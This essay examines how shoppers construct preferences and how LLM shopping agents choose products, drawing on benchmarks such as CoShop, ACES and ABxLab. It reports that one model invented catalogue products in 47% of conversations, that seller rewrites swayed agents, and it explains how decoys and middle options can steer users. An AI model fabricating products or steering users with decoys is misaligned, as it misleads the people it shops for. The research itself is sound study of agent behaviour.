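*Constructive Consumer Choice Processes* (Bettman, Luce and Payne, 1998) argues that people's mental capacity is too limited to keep a ready-made ranking of everything they might buy. They put a ranking together when they need it, and the method depends on the task. *Measuring Constructed Preferences* (Payne, Bettman and Schkade, 1999) concludes that measuring preferences is more like architecture than archaeology, because it helps build a preference rather than uncover an existing one. The paper calls for a "building code", meaning standards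 for how to help someone construct a preference well.

Constructed preferences may not last, either. Simon (2008) found that people's preferences changed while they were making a decision, but that these changes had disappeared a week later in one experiment and within 15 minutes in a second. If an agent saves "would pay 250 euros to halve emissions" after one conversation, that may no longer be true of the user by the time the machine arrives.

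### How the other options affect a choice

Some of the best-known evidence that people construct preferences from the options in front of them is the compromise effect in consumer research, a tendency to choose an option more often when it is in the middle. Simonson (1989), in *Choice Based on Reasons*, asked 372 students to choose products described by two attributes, and varied which products appeared together. When a $299 television with a picture score of 80 wasn't the middle option, 23% of students chose it, compared with 48% when it was. Across five product types, being in the middle raised an option's share by an average of 17.5 percentage points.

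Simonson suggests that people who are unsure how much each attribute matters to them look for a choice they can justify, and a middle option seems to give them some of both attributes. The middle option also gained share when students only read about one of the extremes because it was out of stock. For calculator batteries, its share rose from 40% to 66% in one comparison and from 34% to 60% in another. An agent that mentions an expensive machine could therefore push the user towards the next most expensive one, even if it says the first is sold out.

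In the attraction effect, people become more likely to choose an option when a decoy that is inferior to it is added. Huber, Payne and Puto (1982), in *Adding Asymmetrically Dominated Alternatives*, gave 153 students choices such as one between a beer at 1.80 dollars with a quality rating of 50 and another at 2.60 dollars with a rating of 70. Some students also saw a third beer at 1.80 dollars with a rating of 40. The first beer dominated this decoy because it cost the same and had a higher rating, but the second did not because it cost more. Hardly anyone picked the decoys, but across six product types they raised the share of the product that dominated them by an average of 9.2 percentage points. The effect was smaller when the same people made both choices. When 93 of the students chose again two weeks later without the decoys, that product's share fell from 56% to 53%.

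Machine D is a decoy of this kind because B dominates it but A and C don't. Showing D to the user might make them more likely to choose B.

Researchers dispute whether adding a decoy, an inferior option that resembles one of the others, makes people more likely to choose the option it resembles. *The Limits of Attraction* (Frederick, Lee and Baskin, 2014) reports 19 studies with products that people could taste, see in a photo or recognise by name, none of which found this attraction effect. In some cases the decoy seemed to put people off. The share choosing one brand of bottled water fell from 70% to 52% when a silly-sounding brand of spring water was added. The researchers then tested gambles, varying only how they displayed the chance of winning. A decoy raised the share choosing the riskier gamble from 14% to 28% when the chances were shown as percentages, but only from 24% to 26% when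 they were drawn as shaded wheels. *More Evidence Challenging the Robustness and Usefulness of the Attraction Effect* (2014) reports 91 attempts to produce the effect, of which 11 succeeded reliably.

Later work has found the effect again, with conditions. Hasan, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *A registered report on presentation factors that influence the attraction effect*, fixed their design before collecting data and found a robust effect with both numbers and graphics, although its size depended on which was used and on the order of the options. Rath and Marupudi, in *Re-evaluating the Numerical-Perceptual Distinction in the Attraction Effect*, argue that the decoy has to be easy to compare with the option it is meant to help and hard to compare with the other one, whether the options are shown as pictures or numbers. In one of their experiments, 30 people looked for the disc with the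 lowest price per unit of area. The disc that the decoy favoured got about 59% of the choices between the two main discs, against the 50% expected if the decoy had made no difference. That task had a right answer, though, so the result is better evidence of how people compare things than of what they want.

The compromise effect has held up better. *A meta-analysis of extremeness aversion* (2016) combined 142 experimental results and found that people choose middle options significantly more often than others, though the size of the effect varied a great deal with the method. Simonson later warned that reversals are so easy to produce in a laboratory that researchers may have overstated the extent to which people construct their preferences. That seems fair, since a user with a firm limit of 600 euros won't buy C just because someone put a 1,200-euro machine next to it. The effects matter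 most for users who have no clear view, who are also the users an agent most needs to learn about.

### Choosing the examples

When an agent shows a user some machines and records which one they like, the answer depends partly on which machines it showed. Suppose the agent wants to know whether a user prefers B or C, where C costs more than B and a third machine, A, costs less than both. If it shows A, B and C, B is the compromise. If it replaces A with a machine that costs 1,200 euros, more than C, then C is the compromise. A user without a settled view might pick B from the first list and C from the second, and the agent would store opposite conclusions about how much they care about price.

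The number of examples also affects what people choose. In nine studies with 9,671 participants, *Seemingly More Extreme* found that people chose objectively more extreme options from larger sets. A large set tends to contain several options near each end, so none of them looks especially extreme.

Choosing the machines at random doesn't solve this, because any three at different prices still include one in the middle. The agent could show B and C again later alongside different machines, and treat the answer as a preference only if it stays the same. It could also describe the whole market to the user before narrowing the options. One repeated comparison seems worthwhile for a machine the user will keep for ten years. Chat agents should be especially careful, because a list of prices and test scores is much more like Huber and colleagues' questionnaires than a showroom.

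### Which preferences need more than a question

Not showing examples would be worse, because some preferences can't form without them. *Beyond expert users* (Saracay, Schmidt and Guestrin, 2026) gives the example of hiking boots. A new hiker who has never heard of lug depth, the depth of the tread, can't say how much of it they want. The paper's model of such users, CoPref, starts each user with preferences on only a few attributes and adds others when the agent does something that helps.

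CoPref borrows three categories from economics, where they originally described when a buyer can judge a product's quality: before buying, after using it, or not even then without expert knowledge. Saracay and colleagues use them for what a person needs in order to form a preference:

| Type of attribute | What the user needs | Possible example for a washing machine |
|---|---|---|
| Search | A question | Width |
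| Experience | Examples to look at or compare | Layout of the controls |
| Credence | An explanation | Type of motor |

Examples and explanations can also bring out preferences on search attributes, but a question can't replace either one. Sustainability usually belongs in the last row.

To check that real people fit this model, the researchers asked 25 participants to imagine buying a sweater with an AI agent's help. Each participant faced questions about the same ten attributes, including price, neckline and shoulder style. They could answer, say they didn't care, or ask for examples or an explanation. Every participant needed help with at least one attribute, and 44% asked for both kinds of help at some point. Participants stated a preference in 85% of cases after seeing examples and in 75% after an explanation.

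Apart from gender, no attribute fell into the same category for everyone, so an agent can't work from a fixed list of what needs explaining. A keen knitter and a student, for example, will need help with different things.

The study was small, and most participants were young people recruited by word of mouth. It counted any written answer as a preference. Nobody checked whether participants would have given the same answer an hour later, or liked the sweater it led to, so the 85% and 75% may include short-lived answers like those Simon found.

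### What agents did with users who knew little

Saracay and colleagues then built a benchmark, CoShop, with 300 simulated users shopping for clothes, films or books. Each user represented a real person in an existing dataset, and the target was the last item that person had bought or rated highly. The simulated users started with very few preferences. The average clothes shopper had preferences on about 4 of the 37 attributes that applied to their target.

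An agent could talk to the user for up to five turns, asking at most 20 questions and showing at most 10 items. It then searched the catalogue and recommended five products. The user picked one, using only the preferences they had formed by then. An agent could therefore find the right product and still fail if the user had learned too little to recognise it.

When Claude Sonnet 4.6 received all of a user's preferences at the start, it found the target 94.3% of the time. When it had to help the user form them in conversation, the user ended up with the target only 27.6% of the time. The five models' success rates were:

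| Model | Clothes | Films | Books |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | **56%** | 21% | 6% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 42% | **46%** | **20%** |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 37% | 35% | 11% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 33% | 15% | 1% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 26% | 23% | 8% |

GPT-4.1 mini, a small and older model, had the best average score. Its users finished the conversation with more of their preferences formed, though it was no better at searching. GPT-5.2 tended to start searching early, and ended 37% of its conversations after two turns. About a fifth of its questions asked users to confirm something they had already said. In a version of the test where a question could bring out any preference, GPT-5.2 averaged 57.0%, compared with 27.7% here.

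The models asked many questions and showed examples, but none of them offered the technical explanations that credence attributes need, even though their instructions included a summary of the theory. The examples often added little, because when a user asked for more detail about an item, the models tended to repeat the attributes the user had already mentioned. In 47% of its conversations, Claude Haiku 4.5 invented products that weren't in the catalogue.

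Replacing the models' descriptions of items with complete ones from the catalogue raised GPT-4.1 mini's average success rate from 36% to 46%. Giving models the user's purchase history didn't help. Newer models may explain more than the ones tested, but a shop or developer could improve the descriptions without waiting for a better model.

### What a simulated user can't show

CoPref's users are easier to help than real people in some ways. One example or explanation is always enough, and they never forget a preference or change their minds. A real user might look at six machines, ask what an inverter motor is, and then decide that the type of motor doesn't matter to them.

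In other ways the simulation may be too hard. The researchers sorted attributes by comparing each user's purchases with the catalogue, and classed an attribute as credence if the user's preferred value was rare or one they seldom chose. This made the author's name a credence attribute for all 100 book buyers, though few readers need a technical explanation before they can have a favourite author. Price was a search attribute for only 14% of clothes shoppers. Some of the models' failures may therefore come from attributes that a real person could have discussed without help. A second model had to identify which attributes each message referred to, and it did so correctly for only 74% of questions.

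A more basic problem is that every simulated user has a target from the start. Examples may or may not reveal that target, but they cannot change it, whereas the compromise effect suggests that the options people see can change what they prefer. CoShop measures how well an agent helps users discover preferences. If users construct their preferences instead, there may be no correct item to score against, and a user who was satisfied with a different sweater would count as a failure.

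### When neither machine is better

Some users remain undecided even after good examples and clear explanations. Suppose a user fully understands machines B and C, and C costs 250 euros more. After careful thought, the user can say only that C's advantages are worth between 150 and 400 euros, so they rank neither machine above the other.

The user's indecision between B and C doesn't mean that the two are equally good. The philosopher Ruth Chang has developed the reason in detail, and it is known as the small-improvement argument. If the price of B drops by 10 euros, the user certainly prefers B at 540 euros to B at 550. If B and C had been equally good, this discount would make B better than C. But C now costs 260 euros more than B, which is still between 150 and 400, so the user is as undecided as before. B and C therefore weren't equally good, and neither was better.

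One reply is that the user does have an exact figure, say 270 euros, and just doesn't know it. In that case the preferences are complete and the agent only lacks information about them. Another reply, which the philosopher John Broome has defended, is that "better" is vague, like "bald", so it's neither clearly true nor clearly false that C is better. Chang herself thinks there is a fourth relation besides better, worse and equal, which she calls parity. Two options on a par can be compared, but neither is better than the other and they aren't equal.

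Chang supports this with a second argument. If C cost 3,000 euros, B would obviously be better, so the two could be compared. C's price could then be lowered by 10 euros at a time until it reached 800. Chang finds it implausible that any one of these cuts could make two comparable machines incomparable, and concludes that they must still be comparable at 800 euros. Critics answer that the same reasoning would prove that nobody goes bald by losing one hair at a time.

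An agent can use the test without settling this. It can ask at what prices for B the user would have a clear preference. This user would definitely choose B if it cost less than 400 euros, and C if B cost more than 650. The wider the gap between those prices, the more incomplete the preference. A user who thought the machines equally good would choose B at the slightest discount. But the user may construct these limits on the spot too.

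### Buying when nothing is best

The economist Amartya Sen distinguished the best option, which is at least as good as every other, from a maximal option, which no other option beats. If the user clearly prefers B to A but can't rank C against B, then B and C are both maximal and nothing is best. Sen's example is Buridan's ass, the donkey that starves because it can't rank two haystacks, even though either would be better than starving. Similarly, either machine is better for the user than having no clean clothes.

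So the agent may buy B or C, using any reasonable tie-breaker, such as faster delivery or easier returns. It could also take the middle of the user's range, 275 euros, and choose C because 275 is more than 250. Minimax regret gives the same answer, since choosing C could lose the user at most 100 euros, while choosing B could lose them up to 150. These are acceptable ways to pick a machine, but the agent shouldn't then tell the user that C is the best one for them or store 275 euros as their valuation.

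Chang thinks people in such cases can also commit themselves to one option and so become people for whom it is the right choice. A buyer might decide to be the sort of person who pays extra for lower emissions. An agent can't make that commitment on the user's behalf, which is a good reason to show the user both machines when the purchase is expensive, even if no further fact would help them choose.

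### How swaps can lose money

A rule that allows any maximal option can fail when the agent makes several choices in a row. Suppose the agent has ordered B for 550 euros, and the shop offers to change the order to C for another 250. The user has no preference between the two, so the agent may accept. The shop then offers to change the order back and refund 240 euros, and the agent may accept again for the same reason. The user now has B again but has paid 560 euros instead of 550, and each further round would cost another 10.

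Philosophers and economists call this a money pump. A washing machine shop is unlikely to try it, but an agent told to rebook a flight whenever it finds "something just as good" could accidentally drain its user's money this way, at 10 euros in fees each time. Slovic reports that some participants who kept to their inconsistent answers about bets could be made to hand over money repeatedly without ever playing a bet.

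Several rules prevent this:

- **Swap only for something better.** The agent keeps B unless the user positively prefers the alternative. Each swap is then an improvement, so a series of them can't leave the user worse off. The drawback is that whichever machine the agent happened to order first has an advantage.
- **Remember what you turned down.** Elliott Thornley (2023), in *There are no coherence theorems*, proposes never choosing an option that is worse than one the agent gave up earlier. The agent may switch from B to C, but then can't go back to B at 560 euros because it has already given up B at 550.
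- **Compare whole plans.** Before the first swap, the agent notices that going to C and back ends with a more expensive B, and rules out that plan. This works only if it can foresee the offers.
- **Fill the gap.** The agent picks a figure, such as 275 euros for C's advantages, and sticks to it in every later choice.

Johan Gustafsson, who defends money-pump arguments in a 2022 book, objects to rules that depend on past options. He argues that if B at 550 euros is no longer available, it shouldn't affect what is rational now. That objection has some force for a person deciding how to live, but less for a shopping agent, because the user cares about the total on their bank statement and the agent can log rejected offers with almost no effort. Filling the gap should probably be the last resort, since it is the only one of these rules that requires the agent to invent a preference.

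### Should an agent serve preferences at all?

Satisfying users' preferences looks like a strange goal for an agent if those preferences are partly missing and partly produced by the conversation. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) argues that it is the wrong goal and criticises what it calls the preferentist approach. This approach assumes that preferences adequately represent what people value, that rationality means satisfying them as fully as possible, and that AI systems should do the same on people's behalf.

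One objection to relying on preferences is that they leave out the reasons behind them. Two users may both prefer washing machine C to B, one to cut emissions and the other to impress the neighbours, and a ranking of the machines treats these users as the same. Another objection is that some values can't be put on a single scale, and that a person can be rational without having the complete preferences that a value function requires. Finally, theories of rational choice don't provide a way to judge which preferences are worth serving, so a gambler's wish to keep betting counts as much as any other.

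"Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment" argues that an assistant should follow standards that suit its role, and that the people affected should negotiate and agree on those standards. People already judge human advisers this way. A good pharmacist doesn't just sell whatever the customer asks for, and a good estate agent tells buyers about damp. For a shopping agent, the standards might include showing a fair range of products, explaining what the user is unlikely to know, and not including poor options just to make another look better. The agent could meet all of them even if the user had not yet formed a preference about, for example, a product's emissions.

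There is a good case, however, for an agent to serve the user's preferences. If it serves something else, someone has to decide what, probably the company that built it or the shop that pays it. A user who wants the cheap machine can object on the basis of that preference when an agent orders the expensive one for their own good. The economist John Harsanyi held that a person's own preferences are the final test of what is good for them, but he meant the preferences they would have if they knew the relevant facts and reasoned carefully. That standard accounts for the user who buys cheap machines only because they underestimate how often the machines break. It would also suit many of the people in the Accenture survey who wanted an agent to shop for their idealised selves.

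Defenders can add that role standards still depend on preferences, since people will presumably agree to the standards they prefer. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues could answer that people who negotiate give each other reasons and compromise, which is different from an agent adding up what each of them wants.

Harsanyi's version assumes that careful thought would lead a user to one answer, but when preferences are constructed, two equally honest explanations of the same facts might lead them to different ones. "40 kg of CO2 a year" and "about the same as a 250-kilometre drive" describe roughly the same saving, and a user might pay 250 euros after hearing one but not the other. The agent can't use the user's preferences to choose between these descriptions, so it needs some standard of fair explanation before it can find out what the user prefers. Once the user has a view, though, that standard gives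 the agent no reason to overrule it.

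## What AI agents choose when told nothing

If an agent has no order history and doesn't ask the user anything, its default weights for price and other product details determine which product it buys. Researchers can estimate these weights as they would a shopper's, by changing the details on a page many times, recording what the agent buys, and fitting a choice model to the results.

### Eight products for a typical person

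In *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025) built a mock online shop called ACES, which shows an agent eight products in two rows of four. They used real Amazon listings in eight categories, from toothpaste to washing machines. In the prompt, they asked the agent to find someone a good product, said that the person hadn't "specified particular requirements", and told the agent to buy what would work well for a typical person.

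For each category, the researchers generated 500 versions of the page. They shuffled the products' positions, varied their prices, ratings and numbers of reviews, and randomly added labels such as "Sponsored" or "Overall Pick". Because the changes were random, the researchers could measure the effect of each one separately from the quality of the product. They then fitted a conditional logit, the model that analysts use for people's purchases. The model included a constant for each product to account for whatever stayed the same about it, such as its brand.

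| Coefficient | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price (logarithm) | −1.62 | −1.61 | −2.19 |
| Rating, per star | 4.91 | 8.30 | 5.39 |
| Number of reviews (logarithm) | 0.42 | 0.74 | 0.50 |
| Top row instead of bottom row | 1.22 | 1.05 | 0.34 |
| "Overall Pick" badge | 1.06 | 0.80 | 1.90 |
| "Sponsored" label | −0.14 | −0.25 | −0.26 |

The logarithm means that the price coefficient measures the effect of a percentage change in price, not a change in dollars. To find the price rise that cancels out an extra 0.1 stars for Claude Sonnet 4, multiply the rating coefficient by 0.1, divide by the size of the price coefficient, and undo the logarithm:

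exp(0.1 × 4.91 / 1.62) = 1.35

The product could therefore cost 35% more and still sell as well as before. The same calculation for the other features gives:

| Feature | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 more stars | 35% | 67% | 28% |
| Twice as many reviews | 19% | 37% | 17% |
| Top row instead of bottom row | 113% | 91% | 17% |
| "Overall Pick" badge | 92% | 65% | 138% |

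An extra 0.1 stars on washing machine B, which costs 550 euros, would be worth about 195 euros to an agent that weighs price and ratings as Claude Sonnet 4 does, 370 euros to one that weighs them as GPT-4.1 does, and 155 euros to one that weighs them as Gemini 2.5 Flash does. Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4.1 react almost equally to price, but GPT-4.1 gives ratings nearly 70% more weight. A user who switches from one to the other therefore gets a different trade-off for the same request.

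When the price of a product with a small market share rises by 1%, the agents buy about 1.6% to 2.2% less of it, which Allouah and colleagues describe as broadly similar to estimates for human shoppers. Their statistical model has no term for emissions or breakdowns, so any effect these had on the agents is included in the constants for each product and can't be seen separately.

These weights appear when someone tells a model to choose. *Can LLMs Give Good Product Advice?* (2026) showed models 188 pairs of products with no request and let them report that they couldn't decide. GPT, Llama and Claude Opus 4.8 reported this for every pair. A request for "the best washing machine" gives an agent slightly more information, but an agent that is free to decline or ask may never apply its default weights.

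### Ratings first, then price

In *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior*, Cherep, Ma and colleagues (2025) gave agents a simpler choice in a test called ABxLab. The agent has two browser tabs open, each showing a product from the same category, and must put one in the basket. In the main experiment, the two prices were within 50% of each other and the ratings within 10 points on a 100-point scale. In two thirds of the trials, one page also carried a nudge, a short line such as "This product is a best seller!"

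The study ran more than 80,000 trials on 17 models, and 30 people made 50 choices each from the same pairs. The table shows how many percentage points each feature added to a product's chance of being chosen. An effect of 60 roughly means that the model picked the product with that feature 80% of the time and the other one 20%.

| | Higher rated | Cheaper | Nudged | Viewed first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
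| People | 5.0 | 9.4 | 9.9 | 4.0 |
| GPT-5 | 61.8 | 24.5 | 13.4 | 16.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 46.7 | 32.5 | 37.2 | −9.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 48.8 | 33.8 | 31.2 | −2.0 |
| o4 Mini | 81.2 | 12.4 | 8.5 | 11.1 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 64.7 | 30.2 | 1.4 | 5.2 |
| GPT-4.1 Nano | 2.9 | −0.9 | 0.5 | 88.8 |

Most models reacted more to ratings than to anything else, but GPT-4.1 Nano bought whatever appeared first. In the human results, only nudges had a statistically significant effect.

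Cherep and colleagues then selected new pairs with identical ratings, and the effect of price rose sharply in most models. It rose from 24.5 to 75.5 points in GPT-5 and from 30.2 to 93.2 in Llama 4 Maverick. When the researchers made the prices identical as well, the effect of nudges grew, from 13.4 to 53.3 points in GPT-5.

This resembles a lexicographic rule that puts ratings first and uses price to break ties. The models don't follow it strictly, since price had a significant effect on 13 of the 17 even when ratings differed. Claude Sonnet 4 also breaks the pattern, because price affected its choices less when ratings were equal.

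In a further test with six models, larger differences mostly did not have larger effects. Even doubling the price had only a modest effect, so the models' choices seem to depend more on which product is cheaper or better rated than on the size of the difference, which a trade-off rate depends on.

### Why people look less sensitive

Cherep and colleagues conclude that agents are "strongly biased choosers", partly because the agents reacted much more strongly than the human participants. But a stronger average reaction doesn't by itself show that the agents made a mistake.

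One reason is that the human figures average over people who want different things. Between machines A and C, Thrifty picks the cheaper one and Even picks the one with the better test score. Each has a clear preference, but their average makes them seem to care about neither price nor quality. Repeated trials of one model don't average over different people, so even a moderate preference can produce the same choice almost every time.

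A strong reaction can also be correct. If two products have the same rating and nothing else matters to the user, it is sensible to buy the cheaper one every time, and an effect of 93 points is closer to that behaviour than an effect of 9. People may also have looked at features that the researchers didn't vary, such as the colour of a lamp.

Researchers need a better benchmark than the average human choice to show that an agent has made a mistake. An agent can weigh features differently from its user, react to things no user cares about, or buy a dominated option, and researchers need different evidence to show each of these.

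### Weights that differ from the user's

GPT-4.1's weights would suit someone who would pay 370 euros for an extra 0.1 stars, so they are not wrong for everyone. However, Cherep and colleagues cite research which found that customer ratings often correlate poorly with more objective measures of quality. Even a user who cares a great deal about quality may therefore gain little from an agent that pays heavily for stars.

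A better test compares the agent's choice with a good answer for a particular person. *Can LLMs Give Good Product Advice?* gave models real requests, each with two products, one of which was the reference answer. Claude Opus 4.8 chose a product in 133 of 188 cases, and 63% of those choices matched the reference, compared with 50% expected by chance. The GPT and Llama models' choices matched 57% and 55% of the time, which could be due to chance. These requests included some information about what the person wanted, so an agent using only default weights would probably do worse.

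*AI is changing how consumers shop, but bad recommendations could cost brands* (Broderick, 2026) reports research in which consumers rejected about six in ten of the products that AI assistants suggested. That figure doesn't show how many of the agents had the wrong weights. A shopper may reject a product because it is too wide, because they were only browsing, or because they wanted to see three options before picking one. A 60% rejection rate could be normal for an agent that shows a list, but it would be a serious problem for an agent that had already paid for the product.

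### Position on the page

Position effects are easier to call errors, because no user wants a washing machine for being listed in the top row. If eight products are identical, each position should get 12.5% of the purchases. The ACES coefficients imply that GPT-4.1 would buy the product in the top left corner 37% of the time, while Claude Sonnet 4 would buy the one beside it 27% of the time. Each model would buy the product in the bottom right corner less than 5% of the time.

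When Allouah and colleagues gave the agents a plain text list of products, position still mattered, though the favoured position varied by model. The effect therefore doesn't come from reading a picture of the page. Telling the agents to ignore position didn't help much.

Later studies mostly find smaller effects:

- In *Whose hotel does the AI recommend?* (2026), models recommended a hotel 3.7 percentage points less often in fifth place than in first, averaged over all models. Most models were nearly neutral, but Gemini 2.0 Flash favoured the first hotel by about 26 points.
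- *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (2026) put options in random order and found little position bias in most models, and more in people.
- Wadi and Ma (2026), in *Does Rank Still Matter?*, ran 7,000 shopping sessions with five models. Position affected the final choice mainly when the models were set to a lower reasoning effort, meaning that they did less thinking before they answered.

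The last result may explain much of the disagreement, because Allouah and colleagues left out reasoning models and switched reasoning off where they could. They did this because shoppers want quick answers, so the fast, cheap setting that a shop is likely to use may also be the most biased. But reasoning doesn't always remove the bias. In the ABxLab trials with equal ratings and prices, product order hardly affected GPT-5 and o3, but Gemini 2.5 Pro, which also reasons, favoured the product it was shown second by 47 points.

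Position bias does the user very little harm if it only breaks near-ties. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) found that the bias was concentrated in choices where the two options were almost equally good. In ACES, though, agents chose among real products with different features, and position often counted for as much as a large price difference.

Developers can reduce the problem without a better model by having the agent choose several times from the same list, shuffled each time, and then buy the product it picked most often. This takes more computing time, but that is probably worth it for a 550-euro purchase.

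### Badges and wording

Badges are harder to judge than position, because they may contain information. In ACES, an "Overall Pick" badge raised a product's chance of selection from 10% to 24% with Claude Sonnet 4, to 20% with GPT-4.1 and to 43% with Gemini 2.5 Flash. The agent usually can't tell how a shop awards its badges. A user might want the agent to consider a badge given to products that customers like and rarely return, but wouldn't want it to consider one given to the products that earn the shop the most commission.

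ABxLab's nudges have the same problem. The most effective one described the product as a top pick of Wirecutter, a review site. The second most effective was "Buy 1 Get 1 Free", which saves money for anyone who can use two. The average effect of the nudges therefore mixes reasonable reactions with gullible ones, in both the models and the people.

*A Cue's Hidden Price* (Buecheler, Berbeglia and Guo, 2026) isolated the effect of wording. In one comparison, two products had the same rating and specifications, but one was described as kept by nine out of ten buyers and the other as returned by one in ten, which means the same thing. The researchers then raised the price of the first product until the model chose each one half the time. The extra price at that point measures how much the wording affected the model's choice.

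The study tested seven models, including GPT-4o, in 113,472 trials with headphones and coffee machines. Positive wording of this kind had one of the largest premiums. Six kinds of wording won at least 95% of the time when prices were equal, but their premiums ranged from 1.6% to 21.4% of the price, a difference hidden by a simple count of choices. For washing machine B, that is between 9 and 118 euros.

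Sellers can use these reactions without changing the product. Allouah and colleagues asked a second AI agent to rewrite one product's description to appeal to the shopping agent, without inventing features. Three quarters of the rewrites made no significant difference, but some worked very well, including one that raised a phone cover's share of Gemini 2.5 Flash's purchases by 23.6 percentage points. In *Incumbent Advantage* (2026), an appeal to authority let a challenger beat an established brand in about 73% of trials. Gemini's results were close to 100%, while Claude's varied far more.

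### Buying a dominated option

The clearest mistakes are those that no set of weights could justify. Allouah and colleagues showed the agents eight products that were identical except that one was slightly cheaper, or had a rating 0.1 stars higher. The other seven were dominated. The table shows how often each model bought one of those seven, where choosing at random would give 87.5%:

| Model | One product 1% cheaper | One product 10% cheaper | One product 0.1 stars better |
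|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 63.7% | 32.5% | 57.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.5% | 0.0% | 28.7% |
| GPT-4o | 25.8% | 6.8% | 71.7% |
| GPT-4.1 | 9.3% | 1.2% | 15.1% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 2.8% | 1.2% | 0.0% |

Newer models from the same company made far fewer of these mistakes, and the remaining ones are cheap. A user who misses a 1% discount on machine B loses 5.50 euros. Using the wrong weights can cost much more. If Even's agent bought A instead of C, Even would lose the equivalent of 900 euros by the earlier calculation. No test of this kind would detect that mistake, because A isn't dominated.

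The results also show that the logit model's percentages can be far too low when products differ in only one way. Its coefficients imply that a 1% discount should hardly change Claude Sonnet 4's choices, with the cheaper product chosen about 13% of the time, but it was chosen 99.5% of the time. An extra 0.1 stars should raise a product's share to just under 20%, but the actual share was 71%. Sonnet 4 often passes over a product with a small advantage when everything on the page varies, but usually picks it when nothing else differs.

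The coefficients therefore describe an agent's average behavior on pages like those in the experiment, and its trade-offs can differ on other pages. A developer who wants to know how an agent will trade price against quality for washing machines has to test it on lists of washing machines, with the range of prices and features that a real shop would show.

### When the user mentions one thing

Giving the agent a preference changes its behaviour a great deal, sometimes too much. Cherep and colleagues added a sentence about the user to the task, such as "The user is on a tight budget" or "The user values highly-rated products." The agent then chose mainly by that preference and largely ignored the other attributes. When told that the user highly values expert recommendations, it almost always bought the product an expert endorsed, whatever its price and rating. When told that the user didn't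 trust experts, the endorsement had almost no effect on its choice.

Cherep and colleagues compare this to a switch. With a weight, a tight budget would make price count for more, but quality would still count. Practical, who gives price a weight of 0.4, could truthfully tell an agent about a tight budget. An agent that then considered only price would order A for 350 euros, though B suits Practical much better.

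The test itself may explain some of this. Each profile mentioned only one or two things, so an agent could reasonably conclude that the user cared about little else. In ordinary conversation, people mention what matters most to them and leave out the obvious, such as wanting the machine to work. Agents are better at following hard limits. In ACES, six of the seven models always found the only product within a stated budget.

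In ACES, a milder instruction to prioritise price made the agents much more sensitive to it and reduced the effect of the "Overall Pick" badge, but the badge and the product's position still had some influence. *Whose hotel does the AI recommend?* also found that the weights on price, environmental certificates and hotel chains changed with the description of the traveller.

A test of current agents suggests that briefly describing a need can have a similar effect. According to EconoTimes' *Shopping agents often pick the same products, a16z study finds* (2026), four agents asked for general graphic design software chose Canva in 78% of runs and never chose Adobe. When the request specified professional-level output, they chose Adobe every time. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz ran the test with a partner company, so it is weaker evidence than an academic experiment. Switching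 to Adobe may also be the right choice, since professionals often need different software.

A user can avoid some of this by stating how much more they would pay for a particular benefit, as in "I'm on a tight budget, but I'd pay 200 euros more for a machine that breaks down half as often." None of these experiments tested whether agents apply such a sentence correctly.

### The same machine for everyone

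If millions of people give the same short request to the same agent, its default weights determine what they all buy. Allouah and colleagues ran each model 1,000 times in every product category, changing only the positions of the products. Claude Sonnet 4 chose one Fitbit watch 45% of the time, while the other two models chose it about 25% of the time. Some stapler brands were never chosen.

*LLM Consumer Behavior Theory* (2026) gives two reasons to expect agents' purchases to be more alike than people's. Models tend to reproduce average patterns from their training data, and the leading models come from a few companies that use similar data and methods. In the Andreessen Horowitz test, an agent's choice matched that of at least one other agent 73% of the time, and all four agents agreed in nearly a quarter of cases. This may be partly because agents consider few products. Meta's agent, Muse,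 usually began with a search of Meta's own catalogue that returned at most 50 options.

An agent can make the same choice for different users without making a mistake. If its user is equally likely to be Thrifty, Even or Practical, B is the best compromise, so even an agent that reasons perfectly will buy B for all three. But A and C no longer sell, and the shop may stop stocking them. Better default weights can't prevent this, because the agent needs to know something about each user before it can treat them differently.

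Choosing at random produces variety without matching the option to the user. If an agent picks A, B or C at random, all three machines sell, but Thrifty is as likely to get C as A. *If I Had to Buy Just ONE* (2026), an audit of popular chatbots, found that repeating a request could produce a different recommendation. The user may not realise how arbitrary the recommendation was, because a chatbot can present it as a personal preference. ChatGPT did so in 79% of the responses that recommended a product, compared with 7% for Gemini.

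### After a model update

Default weights can also change without the user or the shop doing anything. When Google replaced a preview of Gemini 2.5 Flash with the official release, the products that the agent bought in ACES changed substantially, and its bias shifted from the bottom row of the page to the top row. After such an update, a user with a standing order for "the best detergent" could start receiving a different brand, and a seller could lose customers without changing its product or price.

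The broad pattern has lasted longer than the details. A later poster by Besbes and colleagues, also titled *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, extended the work to GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.0 Pro Preview. Agents still preferred lower prices, better ratings, more reviews and the shop's endorsement, and they still avoided sponsored products. Different models still favored different positions. An agent's developer can therefore expect the next model to prefer lower prices, but has to measure again how much it will pay for an extra 0.1 stars.

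Those measurements should use the products that people use. *If I Had to Buy Just ONE* compared the consumer versions of ChatGPT and Gemini with the versions that developers reach through a programming interface, which researchers often use for experiments. For the same queries, the websites displayed as sources overlapped by only 12% between the two versions of ChatGPT and by about 15% between the two versions of Gemini. Different sources could easily lead to different recommendations.

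Allouah and colleagues propose that developers or independent testers publish a profile of how each shopping agent reacts to price, ratings, position and badges, and update it with every release. A user could then choose an agent whose defaults are close to their own preferences, or at least learn that their agent would pay 67% more for a rating 0.1 stars higher and tell it not to.

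## Where default weights can come from

Sometimes an agent has no order history and cannot ask the user what they prefer, for example when a new user tells it to buy a washing machine and not to contact them before it arrives. It still needs weights, and one source is other people's preferences.

### Averaging two customers

Suppose the agent knows only the preferences of two earlier customers, Thrifty and Even. Averaging their weights gives 0.475 for price and 0.175 each for quality, emissions and failure:

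| Weights | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thrifty | **0.70** | 0.57 | 0.30 |
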